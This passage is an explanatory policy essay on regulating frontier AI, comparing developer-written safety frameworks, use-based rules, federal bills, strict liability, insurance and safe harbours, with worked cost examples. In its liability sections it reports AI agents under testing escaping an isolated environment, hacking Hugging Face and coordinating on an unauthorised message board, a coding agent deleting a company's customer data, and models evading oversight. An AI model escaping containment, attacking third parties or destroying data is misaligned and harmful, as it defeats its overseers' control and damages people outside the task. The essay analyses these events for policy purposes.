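Legislators have tried several remedies. The EU treats its threshold as a presumption, so a developer can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold that does. California requires a state agency to recommend updates to its definitions every year from 2027. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would instead regulate companies by size, based on their spending on AI research and development, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national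 rules for advanced AI* (2026). A company with a large research budget would stay covered even if it trained its models more efficiently, but the bill would miss a small company with a dangerous distilled model, as would most of California's duties.

### Frameworks that developers write for themselves

Letting developers write their own frameworks makes use of what they know, but it also lets them decide what they can be punished for. Suppose one developer promises that outsiders will test every model, while another promises to "consider" outside testing "where appropriate". If both release a model without any outside tests, California could fine only the first, because the second hasn't broken its framework. This gives developers a reason to promise less.

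Publication discourages weak frameworks to some extent, because customers, journalists and employees can compare them and complain. A developer can still weaken its framework when a competitor gets ahead. Under SB 53, it would have to publish and explain the change, but it wouldn't need the state's approval.

A regulator could respond by specifying in more detail what a plan must contain. Coglianese and Lazer contrast the Massachusetts chemicals law, which required "a good faith and reasonable effort" to find alternatives, with a federal rule on chemical accidents that listed eight subjects a plant's operating instructions had to cover. Detailed requirements are easier for inspectors to check and enforce consistently than vague ones, but they reduce the firm's freedom to adapt, which was the reason for choosing management-based regulation. SB 53 is closer to the Massachusetts law, while the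 EU code is closer to the federal rule because it lists risks that developers must assess and stages the assessment must include.

A good framework may also have little effect on what a company does. When Ford required its suppliers to adopt environmental management systems, Coglianese and Nash asked whether the suppliers had changed their practices or had only produced plans that "looked good on paper". SB 53 provides some protection against this by requiring developers to carry out their frameworks, forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and protecting certain employees who report serious dangers. These provisions don't help if a developer follows a framework that is too weak.

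California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest "large" developer, with revenue of $500 million, and 0.002% for a company with revenue of $50 billion. The EU's maximum fine for the bigger company would be $1.5 billion, or 3% of its revenue. California's law may still influence a large company through publicity, or through how a court treats a broken promise after an accident, but the fine itself is unlikely to change a decision about a major release.

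### Whether the law should regulate use instead

Some opponents of these laws think governments should regulate how people use AI and leave its development alone. Perault (2025) argues for this in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, writing for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups and has a financial interest in light regulation of development.

Perault argues that the law punishes someone who attacks another person with a hammer but doesn't dictate how to make hammers. American law likewise didn't regulate the basic protocols of the internet, but held people responsible for what they did with them. Laws against fraud, discrimination and unfair trade practices already apply to people who use AI, and governments could enforce them better by training prosecutors. Rules on development don't directly protect consumers, and they favour large companies, which can afford dozens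 of lawyers and engineers to deal with them.

Perault's point about cost is serious, but it applies less to later laws. He wrote in January 2025, before California limited most of SB 53's duties to developers with revenue above $500 million. His history is also selective, because governments do regulate how firms make some products, including meat and hazardous chemicals, particularly where customers can't see the danger and an accident could harm many people.

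The hammer comparison works best when a person deliberately causes harm with a finished product. AI can also cause harm before release. A thief could steal a model's weights, or a model that a developer uses internally could evade oversight. Both SB 53 and the EU code address these risks, which a law covering only consumers' use would miss. After release, an AI agent can cause harm that no user wanted. When a coding agent deleted PocketOS's customer data, the user was the victim, and punishing misuse would not have prevented it.

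Some harms are also too large for anyone to compensate. Suppose a developer with assets of $20 billion faces a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the developer can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $20 million. A $100 million precaution that removed the risk would be worth the money for society but not for the developer. Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that liability alone is sometimes too weak to make firms behave well, and a penalty for misuse has the same limit. A process rule can require the precaution in advance if the regulator knows which precaution works.

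Development is also hard to separate from use. If a state forbids chatbots to encourage suicide, the rule is about use, but to comply, a developer may have to change how it trains its model. A duty to test a model before release could plausibly belong to either category.

This distinction could soon have legal force. In June 2026 a bipartisan group in the House of Representatives released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Laws on use and deployment would survive, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). One of the sponsors, Lori Trahan, released a document explaining which laws the draft would affect. They include a California law on disclosing training data, which clearly concerns development. They also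 include part of a California law on watermarks, which identify AI-generated material. A watermark rule applies to a model's outputs, so it could just as easily count as a rule on use.

The draft would also bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control, though state attorneys general could enforce the federal version. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that a federal "ceiling" would stop states from responding to new harms. Overriding state laws would benefit developers, who would follow one set of rules instead of several. The drawback depends on what Congress enacts in return, because states could not correct a weak national standard.

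### Proposals in Congress

The draft Great American AI Act would apply much of California's approach nationwide. Developers with revenue above $500 million would have to publish frameworks covering catastrophic risk, the security of model weights and the risks of internal use, including a model evading oversight. Roll Call reports a maximum penalty of $1 million per day, so the penalty for a continuing violation could soon exceed California's maximum. The draft appeared a few days after President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models.

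In July, members of the same group introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone measure drawn from the longer draft. The bill would require developers to publish model reports, manage risks under a written framework, report incidents and undergo independent audits. These duties would increase with the developer's size. This is again mostly management-based regulation, though audits would let outsiders check whether a developer follows its plan. Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

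Senators have discussed a different approach, a duty of care that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps. A duty of care is still a process rule, but it judges a developer against what is reasonable and not against its own promises, so a company couldn't escape it by writing a vague framework. However, neither the company nor the regulator would know exactly what the duty required until someone decided what was reasonable.

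The government could also block the release of certain models it considered unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The proposal would override state AI laws as well. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, names the main negotiators as the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. As of 14 September, they had not published the bill's text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, expected a difficult negotiation but thought the bill was the most likely route to federal action that year.

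Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, outlined a more demanding plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies. The government could block risky training as well as risky releases. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This wait is purely a rule on development, because it would apply even if no customer ever used the model. The rules would apply to Anthropic, which is a frontier developer, but could also burden its competitors. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

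Other proposals in Congress would rely more on the courts. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a draft from a House Democrat that would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers. A developer could then face a claim for damages even if it had followed every procedure in its framework.

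## Liability for the harm an AI system causes

The prospect of paying damages gives a developer a reason to take care before anyone suffers harm. Strict liability requires the developer to pay for the harm its system causes and lets it choose which precautions to take.

### How a firm weighs care against damages

Suppose a developer sells a coding agent that has a 10% chance each year of destroying $10 million worth of customers' data. The developer can reduce the risk, but each extra precaution achieves less than the one before:

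| Precautions | Cost per year | Chance of accident | Expected damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Backups | $100,000 | 3% | $300,000 | $400,000 |
| Backups and human approval of deletions | $250,000 | 1% | $100,000 | $350,000 |
| Both, and staff who watch the agent around the clock | $450,000 | 0.5% | $50,000 | $500,000 |

Under strict liability the developer bears the whole total, so it chooses backups and human approval. Watching the agent around the clock would cost another $200,000 and save only $50,000 in expected damages. In general, the firm spends the amount *x* that minimises

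*x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*

where *h* is the harm and *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident once the firm has spent *x* on care.

A court needs to find out only how much harm there was and whether the agent caused it, not whether backups work. Suppose one of the company's engineers discovers that a $20,000 change to the agent's permissions cuts the risk to 1% on its own. The developer will switch to it, because its total cost falls to $120,000. A regulation that required backups and human approval would keep the developer paying for both until somebody amended it. Liability therefore accommodates precautions that the legislator didn't foresee better than a fixed standard does.

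Strict liability also affects whether a firm offers a product at all. Under strict liability and without the cheap fix, an agent that earns $300,000 a year before the costs in the table would lose the developer $50,000 a year, so the developer would withdraw it. Under negligence, the developer would pay for reasonable precautions but not for the accidents that happen despite them. It would make $50,000 a year and keep selling the agent, even though the agent's full costs exceed its earnings.

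### Shavell's four comparisons

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four questions that help to decide between liability and safety regulation:

| Question | Favours liability | Favours regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk? | The firm | The regulator |
| Could the firm pay for the harm? | In full | Only in part |
| Would victims sue? | They know who harmed them and have enough at stake | The harm is thinly spread, slow to appear or hard to trace |
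| Which costs less to administer? | Accidents are rare, so few cases reach court | Inspections are cheaper than many lawsuits |

Developers know far more about their models than any regulator does, which favours liability over regulation. Liability is probably also cheaper to administer, since courts act only after someone suffers harm, while a regulator has to read every developer's reports. For some harms, though, regulation has the advantage because victims are less likely to sue. If a hacker empties someone's bank account, for example, the victim may never learn which model wrote the code.

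The ability to pay is the biggest problem for very large harms. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and $500 million of precautions would cut the chance to 0.2%. The precautions would save society

(1% − 0.2%) × $100 billion = $800 million

in expected harm, so they are worth taking. But a firm with $10 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so the precautions reduce its expected payments by only

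(1% − 0.2%) × $10 billion = $80 million

and it won't spend $500 million to save $80 million. It would need assets of at least $62.5 billion before the precautions paid for themselves. Lawyers and economists call a firm in this position "judgment-proof". A low chance of a successful lawsuit has a similar effect. If that chance is one in two, even a firm with $100 billion would save only $400 million, and would also refuse.

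Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, modeled the two weaknesses of liability together with the main weakness of regulation, the regulator's ignorance. In the model, neither liability nor regulation alone led firms to reduce risk by the right amount, and using both was generally better than using either alone. For AI, this suggests combining damages with a few required precautions whose value is already clear, such as protecting a model's weights from theft.

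### Product liability in the European Union

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies a form of strict liability to AI. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that anyone was careless. The directive replaces one from 1985 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

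A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect. A court must therefore decide how safe an AI system ought to be, which it needn't do when rubble from blasting hits a neighbour. Since outsiders can rarely see why an AI system failed, courts can order the company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. If technical complexity makes a defect or a causal link excessively difficult to prove, courts can also presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely.

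Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of data they didn't use for work. PocketOS, a company that lost business records, would have no claim. A developer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence. The defence is most likely to help a developer whose model causes a new kind of harm.

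A companion law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people bring claims based on fault. Claimants could have demanded evidence about high-risk AI systems, and courts would have presumed a link between the developer's fault and the harmful output (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2024, *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*). The EU abandoned the proposal in early 2025 (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025, *Catastrophic Liability*). Victims whose cases fall outside product liability must now rely on each country's general law.

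### American lawsuits and bills

In the United States, general tort law governs most claims for injury. The best-known AI case, *Garcia v. Character.AI*, concerned a 14-year-old boy in Florida who died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed his mother's product liability claim to proceed. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the court accepted that the app could be a product and that her claims concerned its design, not the content of its speech. This early ruling didn't decide whether the company was liable. As the product liability blogger Bexis (2025) pointed out, no court had decided liability in any chatbot case by December 2025. In January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle *Garcia* and several similar cases on undisclosed terms.

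AI agents raise harder questions because they can harm people who have never dealt with the developer. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that about 700 agents carried out the attack, and that more than 1,200 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) found few precedents on who pays for such damage or how careful a developer has to be. Responsibility is also hard to divide because both the developer and the user shape what an agent does.

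Criminal law may not fill the gap, because the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warned that current law might hold nobody liable if an agent did something that would be criminal for a person (Stanciuc, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, 2026). Paul Ohm of Georgetown University was more optimistic about civil claims. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, he argued that judges could adapt long-standing tort principles to AI, but he still encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026).

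The Trump administration also favours liability, but under existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks have both argued that it would work better than new rules. Several proposals would change what a victim has to prove:

| Proposal | Harm covered | What the claimant must show about the developer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Senate, autumn 2026) | Hacking by AI agents | It knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and failed to adopt reasonable safeguards |
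| AI LEAD Act (Senate, 2025) | Harm from AI products | Negligent design, negligent failure to warn, a broken warranty, or an unreasonably dangerous defect |
| CLAIM Act (House draft, October 2026) | Harm from AI agents | Its agent caused the harm; reasonable care is no defence |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill (July 2026) | Catastrophic harm from frontier models | Its model caused the harm |

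According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would amend the federal hacking law to impose civil and criminal liability on developers, and on operators who know that their agents will recklessly cause damage. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases. A developer with reasonable safeguards would not be liable, so courts would have to examine how the developer worked.

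The Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act is closer to a pure outcome rule. Lori Trahan released it as a discussion draft on 7 October, according to Targeted News Service. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the act would help third parties. Hugging Face was such a third party when OpenAI's agents attacked it.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, would limit strict liability to catastrophic harm and to the few companies that train or control frontier models. Under its model bill, a developer could never defend itself by arguing that the AI system had acted on its own. A developer is least likely to be able to pay damages when the harm is catastrophic.

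### Arguments for relying on liability

Kretschmer and colleagues proposed making liability the main way of regulating AI while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. They criticised the draft Act for trying to prevent a vast range of possible harms with detailed rules set in advance. For example, the draft required training data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". No large dataset could meet that standard, and even a perfect one would become outdated as the world changed. They also thought such rules would encourage firms to look for ways around them.

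Their alternative divides liability between the developer and the deployer, the business that puts the system to use:

| Source of the problem | System released once | System continuously updated |
|---|---|---|
| The world changes by itself | Developer | Developer |
| Someone manipulates the system | Deployer | Developer and deployer together |

If a car park uses AI to read number plates and the country changes its plate design, the developer should have to supply an update. If a driver gets in with a fake plate, the car park's operator should bear the loss. But when a chatbot keeps learning from its users, both companies can guard against manipulation, the developer by making the model harder to mislead and the deployer by designing a safer product around it. Kretschmer and colleagues would make them jointly liable. They would also stop developers from using contracts to make customers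 responsible for correcting unlawful results.

The two rows correspond closely to distribution shift and gaming, and in each case liability falls on whoever can best respond to the problem. But the scheme doesn't depend on outcomes alone, since developers could escape liability by disclosing enough about their data and training. Kretschmer and colleagues also acknowledge that a heavy burden on developers could favour large firms, which can bear legal risk more easily, and could slow down work in unfamiliar areas.

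Weil argues for strict liability on the ground that nobody yet knows how to make a frontier model reliably safe. A developer can therefore take every known precaution and still expose strangers to a serious risk. Strict liability makes the developer weigh that remaining risk when deciding whether to release the model, and gives it a reason to invest in safety research that might reduce the risk.

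Strict liability can also encourage firms to look for danger. In the example based on Coglianese and Lazer's work, a firm avoided studying its operations because the regulator might force it to act on what it found. A strictly liable developer pays for harm even if it didn't know about the risk, so ignorance doesn't protect it. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) also presents liability as a direct financial incentive to test for risks before release. The incentive is weaker if damages depend on what the developer knew, because an internal warning then becomes evidence against it.

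### Arguments against relying on liability

If courts blame careful developers and excuse careless ones, the threat of damages does little to encourage care. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009) presents a theory in which such errors make lawsuits unpredictable and discourage useful activity, including innovation. Safety standards can then help innovation by giving firms a clearer idea of what the law expects. Under strict liability, courts don't have to decide whether a developer was careless, but they can still misjudge the cause of an accident or the size of the loss.

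In a statement to US senators, the Institute for Law & AI expected existing law to work well in some respects but warned that it might penalise the wrong people and leave some victims without compensation. Courts may also respond slowly, because they can consider only the cases brought to them. By the time a case over a model's training reaches judgment, the developer may have replaced the model several times.

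### Punitive damages

Weil has proposed a way around the limited-assets problem. When a smaller accident reveals that a developer was running a risk too large to insure, a court would add punitive damages to account for that risk. The developer would then pay for the risk before a catastrophe happened, while it still had the money.

In the $100 billion example, the firm can pay only $10 billion, so it ignores the other $90 billion of potential harm. At a probability of 1%, the part it ignores is worth $900 million. Suppose the same flaw in the model also has a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident that does $50 million of damage. The court would need to set punitive damages at

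$900 million / 10% = $9 billion

in addition to the $50 million in compensation. If the precautions reduce both risks by 80%, the chance of the smaller accident falls from 10% to 2%. The firm's expected payments for it fall by 8% × $9.05 billion, or $724 million. Adding the $80 million from the catastrophe itself, the firm saves $804 million and takes the precautions.

One objection is that the court must estimate the chance of an event that has never happened. If it puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, punitive damages fall to $900 million and the firm no longer takes the precautions. An estimate that is too high may drive a useful product off the market.

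American law is also an obstacle. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour, but Weil would allow them without malice or recklessness. In 2003 the Supreme Court ruled that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in this example is 180 times the compensation.

A developer could also avoid punitive damages by preventing the smaller accident without reducing the larger risk. For example, it might train the model to avoid only the mistake that led to other lawsuits. Courts could reserve punitive damages for accidents whose prevention would also have made a catastrophe less likely, but they would then need to understand the flaw in some detail. The proposal also has no effect if no smaller accident comes before the catastrophe.

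### Compulsory insurance

Weil also supports requiring developers to carry liability insurance. If the firm in the example had to insure the full $100 billion, a premium that matched the risk would be $1 billion without the precautions and $200 million with them. The firm would spend $500 million on precautions to save $800 million in premiums. Liability insurance also helps ensure that victims are compensated. Shavell describes the liability system as an implicit insurer of accident victims, but this implicit insurance is worth little if the developer is bankrupt.

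An insurer can reward a developer's precautions with a lower premium only if it can tell that the developer has taken them. Charging every developer the same premium gives none of them a reason to be careful, and may make them less careful because the insurer covers their losses. To set different premiums, the insurer must inspect developers' methods and decide which ones work. Compulsory insurance therefore brings back process rules, with insurers setting them. Unlike most regulators, though, insurers lose money when they choose badly.

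The available cover may also be too small. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the nuclear industry's liability for radiological accidents at the maximum insurance available to it. Kierans and colleagues note that this ensures quick compensation but leaves a gap between what victims can receive and what an accident might cost. If AI insurers could offer only $15 billion of cover on top of the firm's own $10 billion, the precautions would reduce the expected bill by $200 million, still less than the precautions cost.

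### Harms without precedent

Liability works best for accidents that happen fairly often and that a company can afford to pay for, such as lost databases. A developer that misjudges the risk of such an accident soon finds out, and developers and insurers can learn from past claims, which don't exist for a harm without precedent.

Suppose developers have released 100 frontier models and none has caused a catastrophe. Even if each model had carried a 3% chance of causing one, the probability of seeing none would be about 5%. On that evidence alone, a fair premium for $100 billion of cover could be anywhere from almost nothing to $3 billion per model. Even this range assumes the next model resembles the earlier ones, and a distribution shift could make the true risk higher.

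Developers face the same uncertainty, which weakens Shavell's case for trusting the firm's knowledge. They know more than a regulator about how a model works, but they haven't seen it cause a catastrophe either. If a developer underestimates both probabilities in the earlier example by a factor of ten, it expects the $500 million of precautions to save only $80 million, even if it could pay for all the harm. It would therefore skip them, as would a firm that judged the risk correctly but could pay for only a tenth of the harm. A lawsuit would correct the mistake only after the $100 billion loss.

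### How developers could avoid paying

A company can limit its liability by holding its assets separately from its risky activities, which lawyers call thin capitalisation. Suppose a parent company with $100 billion releases a model through a subsidiary with $1 billion. The precautions then save the subsidiary only $8 million in expected payments, compared with $800 million if the parent were liable. Courts sometimes make a parent pay for its subsidiary, but usually only if the parent has abused the corporate form. Minimum capital rules or compulsory insurance would make it harder for companies to limit their liability in this way.

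Settlements can also protect a developer. A bereaved family may want compensation without years in court, and a company may pay more to keep its internal documents private. Both can benefit, but other developers don't find out which design choices were dangerous, and the case sets no precedent. A company that faces many similar claims can settle the ones it expects to lose and fight the ones it expects to win, so published rulings make its product look safer than it is.

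Developers also control most of the evidence. Kierans and colleagues argue that secrecy about safety measures, testing and governance makes liability hard to establish after an accident. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that AI agents had attacked it, but OpenAI didn't report that the agents were its own until five days later. If OpenAI had said nothing, Hugging Face might have struggled to work out whom to sue.

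The EU lets courts presume a defect when a company withholds evidence. This helps if the evidence exists, but a developer might never have recorded what its agents did. At the Senate hearing, Marius Hobbhahn, founder of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, recommended preserving agents' chains of thought so that investigators can trace their actions and reasoning. A duty to preserve them would be a process rule, but it would make an outcome rule easier to enforce.

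## Laws that excuse or reduce liability for following a standard

A law can also let a developer's methods affect its liability for an accident. In a negligence case, for example, the court asks whether the developer took reasonable care. Some laws and proposals go further and name a standard in advance that protects any developer that meets it, a provision lawyers call a safe harbour.

### How courts decide what care was reasonable

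The best-known test of reasonable care comes from the sinking of a barge, the *Anna C*, in New York Harbor in January 1944. It broke loose after a tug's crew had adjusted its mooring lines, and a tanker's propeller made a hole in its hull. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore the day before and nobody noticed the leak. Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, ruled that the barge's owner should have had someone on board during working hours, so it had to bear a third of its loss from the sinking. In Hand's formula, a defendant is careless if

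*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of a precaution, *P* the probability of an accident and *L* the loss it would cause. Few precautions remove a risk completely, so *P* is best understood as the amount by which the precaution reduces the probability.

Suppose a developer knows of a test that shows whether its coding agent will delete data when a job fails. Running the test and fixing the problem would cost $200,000 and cut the chance of a $20 million loss from 4% to 1%. That would prevent $600,000 of expected harm (3% × $20 million), so skipping the test would be negligent. If the test and fix cut the chance by only half a percentage point, they would prevent $100,000 of expected harm, and the developer could reasonably skip them. A court therefore needs rough estimates of these probabilities, which are easier to get for barges than for a new kind of AI model.

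The developer might argue that none of its competitors ran the test either. Hand rejected this kind of defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), after two tugs lost their barges in a storm. Working radios would have let the crews hear the weather forecast, but few tugs carried them. Hand ruled that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution, so common practice is evidence of reasonable care but not a complete defence. A court had already taken this view in an 1843 case that Hand cites in his *Carroll Towing* opinion. A schooner broke loose in a gale and hit another ship, and the court held the schooner liable because nobody was on board, even though leaving ships empty was the custom in that harbour.

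*Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) applies the same rule to AI, but adds that courts wouldn't expect a developer to use cutting-edge research that is not yet well established in practice. Skipping a test that several companies have used for a year would therefore be stronger evidence against a developer than skipping one that appeared in a paper last month. The claimant must also prove that running the test would have prevented the accident.

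Choi suggests that the standard for doctors and lawyers may suit AI better. Doctors and lawyers are liable only if they depart from an established practice, and they may follow a minority school of thought. This standard would let developers try different methods while experts still disagree. But it would also weaken the rule in *The T.J. Hooper*, because a developer could often excuse not running a test by showing that nobody in the industry ran it.

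### What compliance is worth in court

Suppose an official standard for coding agents doesn't mention the $200,000 test, and a developer meets the standard but skips the test. The law could treat the developer's compliance in four ways. The last column assumes that compliance persuades half of juries when it is only evidence, and three-quarters when the law presumes the developer took care.

| Effect of compliance | Example | Expected damages for skipping the test |
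|---|---|---|
| None | Makers of medical devices that obey a US recall order | $600,000 |
| Evidence of care | The rule in most American states | $300,000 |
| Presumption of care, which the claimant must overcome | Similar to Texas law on products that meet mandatory federal safety standards | $150,000 |
| Immunity | Medical devices with full federal approval | $0 |

The developer will run the test in the first two cases and skip it in the others. A safe harbour can therefore leave developers a reason to do more than the standard requires, but only if claimants still have a good enough chance of winning.

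Breaking a standard usually affects liability more than meeting one. Choi notes that violating a safety statute can prove carelessness by itself, while complying with official standards is persuasive evidence of care but does not automatically prove it. This makes sense if the standard is a minimum. For example, a driver who obeys the speed limit in thick fog may still be driving carelessly.

### Immunity for approved medical devices

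In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court upheld the strongest form of protection. A balloon catheter had burst in Charles Riegel's artery during heart surgery. His doctor had inflated it to 10 atmospheres, above its limit of 8, and the label warned against using it in arteries like his. Riegel and his wife sued the manufacturer, Medtronic, over the catheter's design, labelling and manufacture. But the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the device, and a 1976 law forbids states to add their own safety requirements to the federal ones. The Court ruled 8–1 that a state's tort law counts as a requirement, so the couple's claims failed.

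In the opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, Justice Antonin Scalia argued that a jury sees the patient whom a device injured but not the patients it helped, while the FDA weighs both. The agency spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application for full approval, and a company needs its permission for any later change that affects safety. Most new devices don't get the same immunity because they reach the market by a shorter route, which requires only that they be substantially equivalent to an existing device. In 2005 the FDA authorised 3,148 devices by the shorter route and fully approved 32. Patients can still sue if a company breaks the FDA's rules.

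Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented, partly because the ruling leaves patients without compensation when an approved device proves unsafe. She pointed out that the FDA's approval process for new drugs is at least as rigorous as the one for devices, yet courts had overwhelmingly allowed lawsuits over approved drugs. She also noted that the Court had not decided what happens when evidence of a defect appears only after approval.

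*Bridging the AI Regulatory Gap Through Product Liability*, an article in The Regulatory Review, describes a rule for such cases proposed by Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University. A lawsuit could proceed if it concerned a risk that the FDA didn't consider when it approved the product. A company that learned of a new danger would then have a reason to report it to the FDA. Sharkey calls this the "information-forcing" function of liability, and thinks it is especially useful for AI products that change after release.

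Sharkey's rule would help with distribution shift, because a developer would lose its protection when new conditions created a risk that nobody had considered. But companies could exploit the rule by sending the regulator a list of every danger they could think of, then claiming that the regulator had considered them all. To prevent this, a court would have to check whether the regulator had weighed a risk or only received a document that mentioned it.

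### The Illinois liability shield

In February 2026 an Illinois senator, Bill Cunningham, introduced a bill that would have given AI developers broad protection without any review like the FDA's. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), better known as SB 3444, covered harm that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting on its own in a way that would be criminal for a person. The developer of a frontier model would not be liable if it:

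- did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly;
- published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model;
- published a summary of its risk assessments when it released the model.

A developer could redact both documents to protect trade secrets. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the EU's code of practice or by agreeing to let a federal agency evaluate its models. It didn't have to publish anything for a new model if it could reasonably foresee no material difference from one it had already evaluated.

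A developer could therefore have skipped a known safety test and kept its protection, as long as its protocol didn't promise the test and a court didn't consider the omission reckless. The protection also covered only the largest accidents, so a careless developer could owe $900 million under ordinary negligence law for an accident that did $900 million of damage, but nothing under SB 3444 for one that did $1.1 billion. Some catastrophes would bankrupt a developer anyway, but the largest companies could pay for a good deal of harm above the bill's threshold.

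OpenAI testified in favour of the bill, and its support became widely known in April. A spokesperson said the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology, according to PPC Land (2026). On 17 April, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reported that Anthropic opposed it. Anthropic's head of state and local government relations called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Weil criticised it too, saying developers would get almost complete protection from liability for extreme events in exchange for a very weak requirement. Cunningham had already told Politico that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping relief.

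In May, OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the shield. According to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, the company said it had backed the bill as a step towards consistent national standards, and that some people had mistaken its silence on the shield for support. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill's text. Publishing a protocol and a report was only a condition of the shield, so without the shield the bill would have required almost nothing. Cunningham had also described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI".

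*Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315, a stricter bill that requires outside audits, and that the governor signed it that summer. SB 3444 went back to the Senate's Assignments committee on 22 May, and the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) records no vote on it.

### Protection in exchange for private oversight

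*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary safe harbour for AI developers. The government would authorise and supervise several private bodies, each with its own technical standards and ways of checking compliance. If a developer joined one and the body certified that the developer met a heightened standard of care, the developer would be protected from tort claims over customers' misuse of its models. It would remain liable under other laws, such as those on civil rights and consumer protection.

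Dean Ball, a policy researcher, argues that a single government regulator would adapt too slowly, while private bodies could try different approaches and compete. He also wants these bodies to oversee whole companies, including their internal practices, because a developer may change a model's weights almost every week.

Private bodies could also compete for developers by setting easy standards. Ball includes safeguards against this "race to the bottom". Government supervision matters a great deal because developers choose which body to join, while accident victims have no say.

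Ball's protection is narrower than the Illinois shield because it covers only harm from misuse of a model. If a criminal used a certified developer's model to steal money, the victim couldn't sue the developer over the misuse. But when OpenAI's own agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, no customer had misused them, so OpenAI would have remained liable. Other cases would be less clear, such as when a user gives a coding agent a careless instruction and it deletes a database, because both the user and the agent may be at fault.

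Connecticut's legislature has passed a bill for a voluntary pilot programme in which independent organisations would assess AI systems, Transformer reports.

### Benefits and dangers of a safe harbour

A safe harbour gives developers a reason to join a voluntary scheme. If certification costs $3 million a year and reduces expected damages by $5 million, it is worth buying even if customers don't care about it. A safe harbour also makes costs more predictable, which helps smaller companies that could not survive a large judgment. But a legislature can make a standard compulsory, as California and New York have done for large developers, without offering protection from lawsuits in return. The case for a safe harbour is stronger where lawmakers lack the votes or the technical knowledge to impose a standard.

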